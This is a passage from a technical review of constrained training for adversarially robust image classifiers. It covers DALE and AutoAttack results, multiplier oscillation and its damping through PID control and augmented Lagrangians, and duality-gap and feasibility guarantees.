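Chamon and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but they limited the robust loss instead, to 0.1 and 0.4. They used perturbation radii of 0.01 and 0.02, the larger about 5.1/255, so their results are not comparable with DALE's.

The network with ordinary training had 85.4% accuracy on clean data but less than 15% under attack at a radius of 0.01. Adversarial training for 300 epochs raised accuracy under attack up to fourfold but reduced clean accuracy. The constrained networks were considerably more robust than the ordinary one and had better clean accuracy than the adversarially trained ones.

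However, the baseline was weak. Robey and colleagues obtained 94.0% clean accuracy from ordinary training of the same architecture, so every method in Chamon and colleagues' set-up had a lot of room for improvement. The constrained runs also took two to five times as many epochs as adversarial training (600 to 1,500 rather than 300). Chamon and colleagues expect better tuning and faster optimisers to narrow this gap.

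Their experiment is still the better evidence that adaptation itself can matter, because a constant weight could not reproduce their multiplier's fall from above 200 to 0.5 or less. (At 0.5 the robust loss has a third of the total weight, so the adversary's influence may not have been negligible by the end.) The warm-start test also suggests that adaptation can matter, because the constrained network kept some of its robustness through further training on clean images.

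But this test has no control that starts from an ordinary adversarially trained network. If such a network kept as much of its robustness, the benefit would come from early adversarial training, not from the multiplier. Chamon and colleagues cite earlier work in which restricting adversarial training to the early stages made models more robust. A simple schedule might therefore produce much of the gain.

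### Testing with AutoAttack

Robey and colleagues tested DALE only with FGSM and PGD. The usual standard is now AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. It includes versions of APGD that maximise different losses, and Square Attack, which needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. The paper introducing the *RobustBench* leaderboard cites a large study in which AutoAttack found almost all of the models less robust than their designers had reported.

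Leads of a point or two under PGD often don't survive this test. Wang and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how the order can change:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92 | 51.81 | 46.74 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 52.14 | 47.62 |
| MART | 77.93 | 53.61 | 46.70 |

MART is the most robust of the three under PGD, by about 1.5 points, and the least robust under AutoAttack.

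Larger gains under PGD can also shrink under AutoAttack. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added an activation-rescaling module to a ResNet-18 trained with PGD. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, from 49.12% to 58.66%, but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack, from 44.28% to 47.28%. They also tested an older module, CIFS, which raised accuracy by 2.2 points under PGD and lowered it by 0.6 under AutoAttack.

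DALE's advantage over PGD training at ρ = 0.8 is 2.0 points, about the same as the gain that CIFS lost. DALE may keep more of its gain, because its KL loss resembles the one in TRADES, which lost the least accuracy between the two attacks in Wang and colleagues' table. If DALE lost the same 4.5 points, its best ResNet-18 network would have about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 2026 result for TRADES.

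### Where the best robust accuracy comes from

The leading CIFAR-10 models score far above these figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 as first on the leaderboard, and RobustBench reports 93.68% accuracy for it on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The table lists it with networks that Wang and colleagues trained or used for comparison.

| Network | Training | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
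|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | None | 82.92 | 46.74 |
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD with weight averaging | None | 83.50 | 49.89 |
| PreActResNet-18 | RAAT# | None | 82.76 | 51.65 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | None | 87.49 | 50.96 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | None | 85.35 | 51.88 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Leaderboard entry | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Changing the training method helps a little, but using a larger network helps more. RAAT#, Wang and colleagues' method, uses weaker perturbations for images near the decision boundary and trains the network's predictions to vary smoothly between perturbed versions of an image. It gained 1.8 points over PGD training with weight averaging, in which the final weights are an average over many training steps. With PGD training, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 added 4.2 points under AutoAttack and 4.6 points of clean accuracy.

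That leaves about 22 points between the best of these networks and the leader. The table does not separate the effect of 300 million extra images from that of an even larger network, but size alone is clearly not enough. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a WideResNet-28-10 in ninth place on CIFAR-10 and a much larger WideResNet-70-16 in 43rd. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16, was also trained with synthetic data, in this case 50 million images. It has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy, while the best small network in Wang and colleagues' comparison has 28.08% robust accuracy.

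AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. The model ranked second for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench adds an operator called MeanSparse to the top-ranked network after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench* treats it as the most robust model. But an attack adapted to the operator reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network it was meant to improve, and RobustBench uses this lower figure to rank it.

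More data and larger networks have thus improved clean and robust accuracy together, by far more than DALE gained from moving along the trade-off between them. Multipliers could still be useful at that scale, because updating ν would add little to the time per batch, and avoiding a search over loss weights matters more when a single run takes a great deal of compute. The ResNet experiments are too small to show whether a suitable ρ could be chosen in advance for such a run, or whether the multiplier would settle.

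### Attacks outside the perturbation set

A multiplier on clean loss does not directly protect against perturbations outside Δ, because it changes the weight on the robust loss but not the set of perturbations available to the adversary. Robey and colleagues trained and tested DALE at the same ℓ∞ radius on each dataset, so their results don't show whether it protects against perturbations outside Δ. Chamon and colleagues tested with a stronger attack than the one they used in training, which helps check whether the inner search was too weak but doesn't introduce a new kind of perturbation.

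Robustness to one norm carries over only partly to others. For ten ℓ∞ models from RobustBench, *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 points to the worst case over several norms. Perceptual adversarial training improved accuracy against attacks not used in training, but it did so by changing Δ, with a preset penalty on perturbation size.

The nearest evidence from constrained training is Chamon and Ribeiro's Fashion-MNIST experiment with randomly drawn radii, but a method with fixed weights could also draw its radii at random. Multipliers could still help combine several kinds of attack, with a separate limit on the loss under each. Training would then shift weight towards whichever attack violated its limit, much as per-class multipliers shift weight towards the hardest class. Training would still have to include every kind of attack.

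## Why multipliers oscillate and how to damp them

Shifting weight between losses works only if the multipliers settle, but under plain dual updates they often oscillate. Because ν adds up past violations, it is still too large when the network first satisfies the constraint, so the parameter updates push the clean loss further below ρ than necessary. While the constraint is slack, ν shrinks, and by the time the clean loss climbs back to ρ, ν is too small and the network violates the constraint again.

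Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained this cycle as a damped oscillation, like that of a weight on a spring. Oscillation is still a practical problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a serious issue for primal-dual methods.

### The oscillation in one variable

Take the problem of minimising ½x² subject to x = 1. Writing the constraint as 1 − x = 0 makes the right multiplier positive, with ν = 1 at the solution. If the steps are very small, descent on x and ascent on ν become

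$$x' = -x+\nu,\qquad \nu' = k(1-x)$$

where a prime is a derivative with respect to training time and k is the speed of the dual updates relative to the primal ones. Differentiating the equation for x and substituting the one for ν gives

$$x''+x'+k(x-1)=0$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with stiffness k and friction 1 (the coefficient of x′). The solutions oscillate when k exceeds 1/4.

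With k = 1 and both variables starting at 0, x first reaches 1 at time 2.4, when ν has risen to 1.30. Because ν is then larger than x, x keeps rising, to a peak of 1.16. By time 6.0, ν has fallen to 0.95 and x drops below 1 again.

More friction would help, and a quadratic penalty ½ω(1 − x)² supplies it. The penalty adds ω(1 − x) to x′, so the equation becomes

$$x''+(1+\omega)\,x'+k(x-1)=0$$

Replacing ν with ν + ω(1 − x) in the weight update has exactly the same effect. Oscillation stops when (1 + ω)² reaches 4k, so when k = 1, it stops at ω = 1. This is critical damping, the least friction that prevents oscillation.

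| k | ω | Highest x | Time until x stays within 1% of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 42.1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.16 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.44 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 21.9 |

Going from k = 1 to k = 4 nearly triples the overshoot and saves almost no time. Too much damping also slows convergence. At ω = 9, the penalty quickly brings x to about 0.9, but the multiplier then closes the remaining gap at a rate of only 0.1.

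### Where the friction comes from

For an objective f and a constraint g = 0, Platt and Barr's general equation is

$$\theta''+A\,\theta'+k\,g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\nu\nabla^2 g$$

The matrix A acts as friction. If it is positive definite and the variables stay bounded, the system loses energy and settles on a solution. In the example above, all the friction comes from the curvature of ½x². If the objective and the constraint are both linear, A is zero and the variables circle forever, as they do for the function xy.

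Neural networks can have negative curvature, which makes the oscillation grow. In the earlier problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.6, the solution has ν = 0.75 and curvature A = −0.8 − 0.75 × 0.6 = −1.25, so any small error grows. A penalty adds ω times the squared slope of the constraint to A. The squared slope is 0.64 here, so the friction becomes positive once ω exceeds 1.95.

Platt and Barr ran into this problem when they used a network to recover a permutation matrix from a noisy signal. The plain method oscillated without damping. A penalty weight of 0.2 was enough for both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 matrices, and any weight from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

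### Slower dual steps and more weight steps

The simplest remedy is to lower η_d, which corresponds to a smaller k. This takes more time, as the table shows, and the network violates its constraint for longer. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning have relied on a slowly changing multiplier, but that training may pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

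Their experiments showed that faster dual steps made the oscillations smaller, which seems to contradict the table. The results probably differ because the systems are disturbed differently. Their agents kept finding new ways to earn reward, which pushed the safety cost up throughout training. Faster dual steps also help in the one-variable example if x starts at 1 and only ν starts at the wrong value. With ν starting at 0, the largest violation falls from 0.55 at k = 1 to 0.21 at k = 16. At the fastest setting in their experiments, however, the multiplier swung between extremes and the agents earned less reward.

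Another remedy is to take several weight steps for each dual step. If the weights always minimised the Lagrangian exactly, x would equal ν in the one-variable example, and ν would approach 1 without oscillating, whatever the value of k.

This fails without convexity. In the cosine problem, when ν is below 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at x = π/2, where the constraint is violated by 0.4, so ν rises. When ν is above 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at x = 0, where the constraint has slack of 0.6, so ν falls. As a result, ν oscillates around 1 while x jumps between the ends of the interval and never comes near the solution at x = 0.64.

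### PI and PID control

Stooke and colleagues borrowed their remedy from control engineering. A plain multiplier is an integral controller, since it sums past errors, and such controllers tend to lag. In their plots, ν trailed the safety cost by a quarter of a cycle. They added a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to its growth. Writing g_t for the violation at step t, the PID rule is

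$$I_t=[I_{t-1}+g_t]_+,\qquad \nu_t=\big[K_I I_t+K_P\,g_t+K_D\,[g_t-g_{t-1}]_+\big]_+$$

Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the plain method. The integral term is necessary because the proportional term vanishes when the violation does, so it could not hold ν at a positive value.

Tests of the rule used simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. On one of the harder tasks, K_P = 1 removed the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200 and kept rewards high. In all four environments where K_I was varied, proportional control reduced total violations for K_I below 0.1, so the dual step size needed less careful tuning. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

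Two of their other changes would carry over to robust training. They divided the policy gradient by 1 + ν, so that a large multiplier didn't also enlarge the step. They also rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, and training then ran almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. DALE combines a KL divergence with a cross-entropy, which can differ in scale as rewards and costs do.

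Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID gains rarely transfer between tasks. Their controller estimates the disturbance acting on the cost and cancels it. It also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly to the limit, so the multiplier never has to close a large gap at once. The method reduced the violation rate by up to 74% on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks.

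Their rule expands to PID control on the distance to the moving target, plus a small correction. The moving target may therefore account for much of the gain. It would be easy to try in robust training by starting ρ near the initial clean loss of about 2.3 and lowering it gradually.

### Momentum pushes the wrong way

Without the derivative term, and ignoring the points where ν reaches zero, the PID rule can be written as a change in ν:

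$$\nu\leftarrow\big[\nu+\eta_d\,g_t+\omega\,(g_t-g_{t-1})\big]_+$$

Optimisation researchers call this optimistic ascent. The extra term lowers ν when the violation is shrinking, even if the constraint doesn't yet hold.

Momentum looks like a natural alternative, since it speeds up ordinary training. It keeps a running sum φ of past steps:

$$\varphi\leftarrow\beta\varphi+\alpha\,g_t,\qquad \nu\leftarrow[\nu+\varphi]_+$$

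The table applies each rule to the violations from the earlier five-epoch example. Plain and optimistic ascent use η_d = 0.5, and optimistic ascent uses ω = 0.5. Momentum uses β = 0.5 and α = 0.25, so that each violation eventually adds as much to ν as it does under plain ascent. (In real training, the losses would respond to the different multipliers.)

| Epoch | Violation | ν, plain | ν, optimistic | ν, momentum |
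|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.650 | 0.300 | 0.525 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.563 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.575 | 0.150 | 0.569 |

With momentum, ν is still rising in epoch 5, after two epochs of slack. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, proved why. Momentum is PI control on a smoothed error, with a proportional gain of

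$$-\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

For the values in the table, this gain is −0.5, the opposite of the gain in the optimistic column. Positive momentum thus reduces damping when the multiplier needs more. Nesterov's variant never has a positive gain either. Negative momentum has a positive gain, but its single parameter β sets both the gain and the smoothing.

Adam, which also uses momentum, was among the methods that failed to settle in their tests. Chamon and colleagues used Adam to update the multiplier in their robust training, changing only the step size from its default settings. They attribute their long training times to the interaction between primal and dual updates. Adam's momentum may have made that interaction worse.

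### The augmented Lagrangian and its equivalence with PI control

The augmented Lagrangian puts the quadratic penalty into the objective. For a constraint g ≤ 0 it is

$$L_\omega(\theta,\nu)=f(\theta)+\frac{1}{2\omega}\Big([\nu+\omega g(\theta)]_+^2-\nu^2\Big)$$

The augmented Lagrangian has the same gradient as the ordinary Lagrangian, except that [ν + ωg]₊ replaces ν. With ν = 0.4 and ω = 1, a violation of 0.2 raises the effective multiplier to 0.6, while slack of 0.4 or more lowers it to zero.

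In the one-variable example, a penalty alone would leave x at ω/(1 + ω), which falls short of the constraint for any finite ω. The multiplier makes the solution exact, so the penalty only has to damp the oscillations and can be much weaker.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved that this method and optimistic ascent are the same algorithm when the constraint is an equality. Suppose each round takes one weight step on the augmented Lagrangian and then adds η_d g_t to ν, where g_t is the new violation. The next weight step uses the effective multiplier m_t = ν_t + ωg_t, which has changed by

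$$m_t-m_{t-1}=\eta_d\,g_t+\omega\,(g_t-g_{t-1})$$

This is the optimistic update. With matching starting values, both methods produce the same weights at every step. The weight optimiser can be Adam or any other first-order method, since both methods give it the same gradients.

The result also shows that PI control has the same extra curvature term, ωg∇²g, that the penalty adds to the friction. Stooke and colleagues argued that PI control avoids this term, but their multiplier already includes ωg, so ν∇²g contains it.

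The equivalence is weaker for inequality constraints, such as a limit on clean loss. The two methods clip negative multipliers at different places, so their paths can differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that both methods converge locally to the same solutions if every constraint that holds with equality has a positive multiplier. With a large enough ω and small enough steps, these solutions include every local solution that meets standard regularity conditions. Plain descent-ascent can fail to converge to some of them, as in the cosine problem.

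The proof covers one first-order weight step per dual step. If the weights take several steps, only the first matches the augmented Lagrangian. The later steps keep the multiplier fixed and minimise the ordinary Lagrangian, which lacks the extra damping. Second-order weight updates also break the equivalence, because they lack the penalty's curvature. In both cases Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian. For DALE, the proof therefore supports optimistic ascent if ν changes after every batch, but not if it changes once per epoch.

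The smallest ω that removes oscillation depends on the unknown solution, so a large ω is safer, but it also makes the problem ill-conditioned. In the one-variable example with ω = 9, part of the error shrinks at a rate of 9.9 and the rest at 0.1. The iteration would diverge with primal steps much larger than 0.2, and at 0.2 the slow part shrinks by only 2% per step.

Liu and O'Neill (2026), in *An Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Method for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*, criticise raising the penalty ω on a fixed schedule, because it can grow far too quickly. Their method multiplies ω by a constant only when the violation has not shrunk by a set factor since the last round. With noisy data, it also lengthens the inner training run until the weights are accurate enough. The method beat fixed schedules on standard test problems, and its worst-case guarantee matches the best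 known for such methods, up to logarithmic factors. That guarantee assumes smooth functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien applied a similar rule to optimistic ascent, doubling ω whenever a step failed to cut the violation by at least 1%. The rule reduced the multiplier's overshoot, but the test problem, minimising ½x² subject to eˣ = e, had only one variable.

### Experiments on sparsity and fairness

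The best evidence from image classifiers concerns sparsity. Sohrabi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a separate constraint that each layer keep at most 30% of its weights. Their controller, νPI, is the PI rule with optional smoothing, where ν is the smoothing coefficient. Another method in the comparison, dual restarts, resets a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint holds. The last two columns give the density of the sparsest and densest layers, in percentage points relative to the 30% limit.

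| Multiplier update | Test accuracy | Sparsest layer | Densest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 84.1 | −27.8 | −5.2 |
| Momentum, β = 0.3 | 82.5 | −26.3 | −2.3 |
| Momentum, β = −0.5 | 83.6 | −26.5 | −7.9 |
| Dual restarts | 85.3 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| νPI, proportional gain 8 | 86.2 | −1.7 | +0.1 |

Plain ascent removed far more weights than the constraint required, and the network lost about two points of accuracy compared with νPI. In robust training, the same overshoot would push the clean loss well below ρ and sacrifice robustness. As the proportional gain increased, the overshoot shrank steadily until the networks began to violate the constraint, so a bisection search can find a good gain.

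Dual restarts do nearly as well here, but they depend on knowing exactly whether the constraint holds. If ν were at its correct positive value and the average loss were at ρ, about half of all batches would appear to have slack, and each of those would reset ν to zero.

Noise also affects the proportional term. In a fairness task with ten constraints on income predictions, νPI without smoothing was unstable, even though Sohrabi and colleagues measured the constraints on the whole training set once per epoch. With a smoothing coefficient of 0.99, νPI reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for plain ascent. Both ended with a maximum constraint violation of about 1.7%, so damping improved accuracy and speed but not final constraint satisfaction.

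*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) tests the augmented Lagrangian on predictions of reoffending. The constraints limit how much a prediction may change when the person's recorded gender or race changes. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the multipliers kept cycling, most visibly for the constraints that were hardest to satisfy. The multipliers were much smoother with the augmented version, which also closes the duality gap under mild conditions. Changing the recorded gender altered 1.5% of the final network's predictions, down from 7.6%.

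The ordinary Lagrangian method did about as well when each prediction used a network picked at random from the later part of training, but that requires storing and running many networks. Boero and colleagues used the same hyperparameters, including the dual step size, for both methods. A step size tuned for the ordinary method might have narrowed the gap.

None of these experiments trained a network against adversarial perturbations. The two main robust training experiments, by Robey and colleagues and by Chamon and colleagues, added no damping to the multipliers. Some of the early peak in Chamon and colleagues' multiplier was probably overshoot, although the right value may also have changed as the network learned.

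### When the violation comes from an attack

Damping should transfer fairly directly to DALE's formulation, because measuring the clean loss needs no attack. The main obstacle is batch noise. If the clean losses of individual images have a standard deviation of 1, their average over a batch of 128 has a standard deviation of about 0.09. With ω = 1, the effective multiplier would fluctuate by that amount, about half of the 0.17 that corresponds to TRADES's usual weight. Smoothing or a smaller ω would be necessary.

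Constraining the robust loss is riskier because a weak attack can underestimate that loss, and even a well-damped multiplier will then settle at too low a value. The theory also assumes a smooth constraint, but the robust loss is not differentiable everywhere.

Damping could even speed up a collapse in robustness. Suppose the limit is 1.0 and training uses FGSM. When catastrophic overfitting sets in, the measured loss might fall from 1.2 to 0.3 while the true robust loss rises. With η_d = 0.5, plain ascent lowers ν by 0.35. Optimistic ascent with ω = 0.5 lowers it by 0.80, because it also responds to how fast the measured loss fell.

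Using a stronger attack only for the dual update would reduce this risk with moderate extra computation. Fifty PGD steps on 1,000 images take 50,000 gradient computations, about 9% of an epoch of ten-step training on 50,000 images. But with one dual update per epoch, optimistic ascent is no longer equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian. The damping would then have to come from an explicit penalty on each batch, whose gradient would still be computed with the weak attack.

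## Whether the trained network meets its constraints

Even a well-damped multiplier can settle at its optimal value for the dual problem while the network still violates a constraint. A toy problem with only two possible networks shows why.

### A duality gap with two networks

Suppose training can produce only A or B, and the clean loss must not exceed 0.6.

| Network | Clean loss | Robust loss | Lagrangian |
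|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.4ν |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.4ν |

Only network A satisfies the constraint, so the constrained optimum is A's robust loss, 2.0. The dual function is the lower of the two networks' Lagrangians, which is B's when ν is below 1.5 and A's when ν is above it. Its maximum is 1.4, at ν = 1.5, where the two Lagrangians are equal. The duality gap is therefore 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6. Both networks minimise the Lagrangian at this multiplier, but B violates the constraint.

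Fixing the weight ν at 2 would select A. With dual updates, ν falls because A has slack. Once ν is low enough to select B, B's violation raises it again.

Choosing between networks A and B by coin toss gives an expected clean loss of 0.6 and an expected robust loss of 1.4, which equals the dual optimum. This is the best random mixture, and no single network in this example can match it.

### Why richer networks shrink the gap

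The gap disappears if we add a network whose predicted probabilities are always the average of A's and B's. Cross-entropy is convex in the probabilities, so this network's clean loss is at most 0.6 and its robust loss is at most 1.4.

Real networks can only approximate such mixtures. Suppose that for every mixture, some network's outputs differ from it by at most a, and that the loss changes by at most M per unit of output. With M = 1 and a = 0.05, the approximation can raise either loss by 0.05, so a mixture with a clean loss of 0.55 leaves enough room for the network to stay feasible. Here, lowering the clean loss by one unit raises the robust loss by 1.5 units, so that mixture has a robust loss of at most 1.475. The network that approximates it has a robust loss of at most 1.525, which is only 0.125 above that of the coin toss.

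The general bound has the same two parts. With P* for the constrained optimum and D* for the dual optimum,

$$P^\star-D^\star\;\le\;(1+\tilde\nu)\,Ma$$

where ν̃ is the multiplier for the tightened limit. One Ma pays for the approximation and ν̃Ma pays for tightening the limit. Chamon and Ribeiro proved an approximation error of this form for convex losses. Chamon and colleagues extended it to non-convex losses such as error counts, provided that the data distributions have no point masses and that the mixtures form a class in which one can splice two functions together, using each on part of the inputs.

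### What finite data adds

Training sees N examples instead of the whole population. Let ζ be the most by which a training average can differ from the true average, for any network in the class, with high probability. Writing D̂* for the dual optimum on the training data, Chamon and colleagues prove

$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\;\le\;(1+\bar\nu)(Ma+\zeta)$$

where ν̄ is the largest of the multipliers involved. Proposition 4.4 of Robey and colleagues covers the limit on clean loss, with separate errors for the robust and clean losses:

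$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\;\le\;Ma+(1+\bar\nu)\max(\zeta_R,\zeta_C)$$

It adds that some minimiser of the Lagrangian at the best multiplier has a clean loss of at most ρ + ζ_C. Here ρ has no multiplier, although the other two bounds include one and the argument about tightening the limit suggests that this bound needs one too.

Each quantity in these bounds can be large for a real network:

- **Richness, a.** Larger networks approximate mixtures better, but nobody knows a for a given architecture.
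- **Steepness, M.** The slope of cross-entropy is 1/p at probability p, which has no upper limit. If the network never assigns less than 0.01 to the true class, M is 100 and the loss is at most 4.6.
- **Sampling error, ζ.** This shrinks with the square root of N and grows with the flexibility of the class, which theorists often measure by its VC dimension. For losses up to 4.6, 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of only 1,000, the standard formula gives 2.2 at 95% confidence. Guessing at random among ten classes has a loss of 2.3.
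- **The multiplier.** If some network satisfies the constraint with slack s to spare, the multiplier is at most the largest possible loss divided by s. With Ma + ζ = 0.01 and a largest loss of 4.6, a slack of 0.1 gives an error bound of 0.47. A slack of 0.01 gives 4.61, which is no bound at all.

The theorems therefore show how the error depends on model size, data and strictness, but they don't certify any network of practical size. A further problem for the robust loss is that Robey and colleagues assume ζ_R shrinks with more data, citing growing evidence that it does for deep networks.

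The theorems' requirement of a model with slack in every constraint also excludes problems where more data never helps. Chamon and colleagues construct such a problem with two candidate models, where the better one meets two constraints exactly, with no slack. On any finite sample, random error pushes one of its constraint values over the limit, so solving the constrained problem on the sample always selects the worse model.

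Limiting a nonnegative loss to zero leaves no slack, which is a problem for the paraphrase constraints of Lin and colleagues. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) raises the same difficulty for constraints of the form h = 0. Existing guarantees no longer apply if h = 0 is rewritten as h² ≤ 0, and replacing it with a very narrow band around zero can make the problem ill-conditioned. The paper's bound depends on how far nearly feasible weights can be from feasible ones.

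### From a good multiplier to a feasible network

Robey and colleagues prove only that some minimiser of the Lagrangian is feasible. In the toy problem that minimiser is A, but training might return B. Optimisation researchers call this problem primal recovery. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their main convergence theorem concerns the value of the Lagrangian and doesn't guarantee that the final network is even approximately feasible.

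Averaging over the whole run does give a guarantee. Each plain dual update changes ν by at least η_d times the current violation, with slack counted as negative. Adding up T updates from ν = 0 gives

$$\text{average violation}\;\le\;\frac{\nu_T}{\eta_d\,T}$$

If the multiplier ν ends at 1.5 after 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.5, the average violation is at most 0.003. This bound doesn't require convexity, and it holds even if the weight updates are poor, as long as ν stays bounded. It applies to a predictor that picks one of the saved networks at random each time. Chamon and colleagues prove that this predictor is also nearly optimal if every weight update nearly minimises the Lagrangian. The calculation works only for plain updates to ν. Chamon and colleagues used Adam for the multiplier in their robust training, and Adam rescales each violation.

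Few users would store and run hundreds of networks. In a convex problem they could average the weights instead, but a neural network with the average of two networks' weights may behave like neither of them. Averaging the predicted probabilities would preserve the guarantee for cross-entropy, but every network would still have to run on every image.

### What theory offers for a single network

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, measured how often the network at a given training iteration violates its constraints. They trained networks to predict reoffending under fairness constraints, a task that Boero and colleagues later used. After accuracy had settled, the network violated each constraint but one on 30–45% of iterations, and it violated at least one constraint on 85% of iterations. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would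 therefore usually give an infeasible network.

They also prove that the violations must be small if the network is rich enough. The main idea is that a tie between two very different networks, like A and B, cannot survive in a rich class. Suppose the objective is strongly convex in the network's outputs with constant μ, and two networks whose outputs are a distance d apart both minimise the Lagrangian. The average of their outputs would lower the Lagrangian by at least μd²/8. A real network close to that average gives back at most (1 + ν)Ma, and it cannot beat the minimum, so

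$$d\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{8(1+\nu)Ma}{\mu}}$$

With ν = 1.5, M = 1, μ = 1 and a = 0.05, the outputs can be up to 1 apart, so one network can still be feasible while the other is far from feasible. Reducing this distance, d, to 0.1 requires a = 0.0005. The full theorem of Elenter and colleagues bounds how far the constraint values of any minimiser at the best multiplier can be from those of the ideal solution. This bound has the same square-root dependence on the approximation error, so making it ten times smaller requires an approximation a hundred times better.

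The experiment agrees with the theorem. The last network had about the same accuracy and constraint satisfaction as one chosen at random from late in training, so the frequent violations must have been small. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the network's capacity increased. However, the experiment varied capacity by projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions, which also removes information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of network size.

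The theorem doesn't directly apply to robust training. It assumes smooth losses, but the maximum of the loss over δ has kinks. It also assumes a strongly convex objective, and cross-entropy isn't strongly convex because it stays the same however the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

### What the augmented Lagrangian adds

The augmented Lagrangian can separate A from B. At ν = 0 it adds ω/2 times the squared violation, so B's value becomes 0.8 + 0.08ω while A's stays at 2.0. With ω = 20, B's value is 2.4, so A is the only minimiser and the dual value rises from 1.4 to the constrained optimum of 2.0. This closes the gap without creating a network with a robust loss of 1.4.

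Boero and colleagues prove that this works generally, under several conditions:

- The objective has a lower bound, and the losses and the network's outputs are continuous.
- The set of nearly feasible weights with a good objective is closed and bounded. ReLU networks fail this condition unless something limits their weights, because multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by it leaves the outputs unchanged.
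- For finite multipliers to attain the optimum, the losses must be twice differentiable in the weights, the gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, and the curvature at the solution must be positive in the directions the constraints allow.

Under these conditions, the richness term Ma drops out of the error, leaving only sampling error. The networks also become feasible in the limit without averaging. This requires each weight update to get ever closer to the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, which nobody can verify for a deep network. If gradient descent gets stuck near B, the penalty has not helped. In robust training, both ReLUs and the maximum over δ would also violate the smoothness condition.

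### Limits that no network can meet

All of these results assume that a feasible network exists. In the one-weight example with robust loss θ², suppose the clean loss is instead (θ − 2)² + 0.25, which is never below 0.25. As the limit ρ approaches 0.25 from above, the multiplier ν grows without bound. It is 19 at ρ = 0.26 and 199 at ρ = 0.2501. At ρ = 0.2, every step violates the constraint by at least 0.05, so ν keeps growing throughout training. The weight approaches 2 and the robust loss approaches 4, the same values that minimizing the clean loss alone would give.

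The user rarely knows where the floor is. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, a 2024 paper on limiting forecasting losses, explains that the effect of tightening a constraint depends on the model class, the unknown data distribution and the learning algorithm. It adopts a remedy from Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which lets training relax the limit at a cost:

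$$\min_{\theta,\;u\ge0}\;R(\theta)+h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le\rho+u$$

At the solution, relaxing the limit slightly further would add as much to the cost h as it would save in robust loss. The saving per unit is the multiplier, so h′(u) = ν. With a quadratic cost h(u) = βu²/2, this gives u = ν/β, a formula that *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also uses. The dual update becomes

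$$\nu\leftarrow\big[\nu+\eta_d\,(C(\theta)-\rho-\nu/\beta)\big]_+$$

The new term drains ν in proportion to its size, so ν stops growing. For the impossible limit of 0.2, the solutions are:

| β | ν | Relaxation u | Clean loss allowed and reached | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 3.24 |

The algorithm of Hounie and colleagues updates the relaxation u with a separate gradient step, so it also works with other cost functions. When there are several constraints, it relaxes the ones that are harder to meet by a larger amount, so the user doesn't have to guess a separate level for each.

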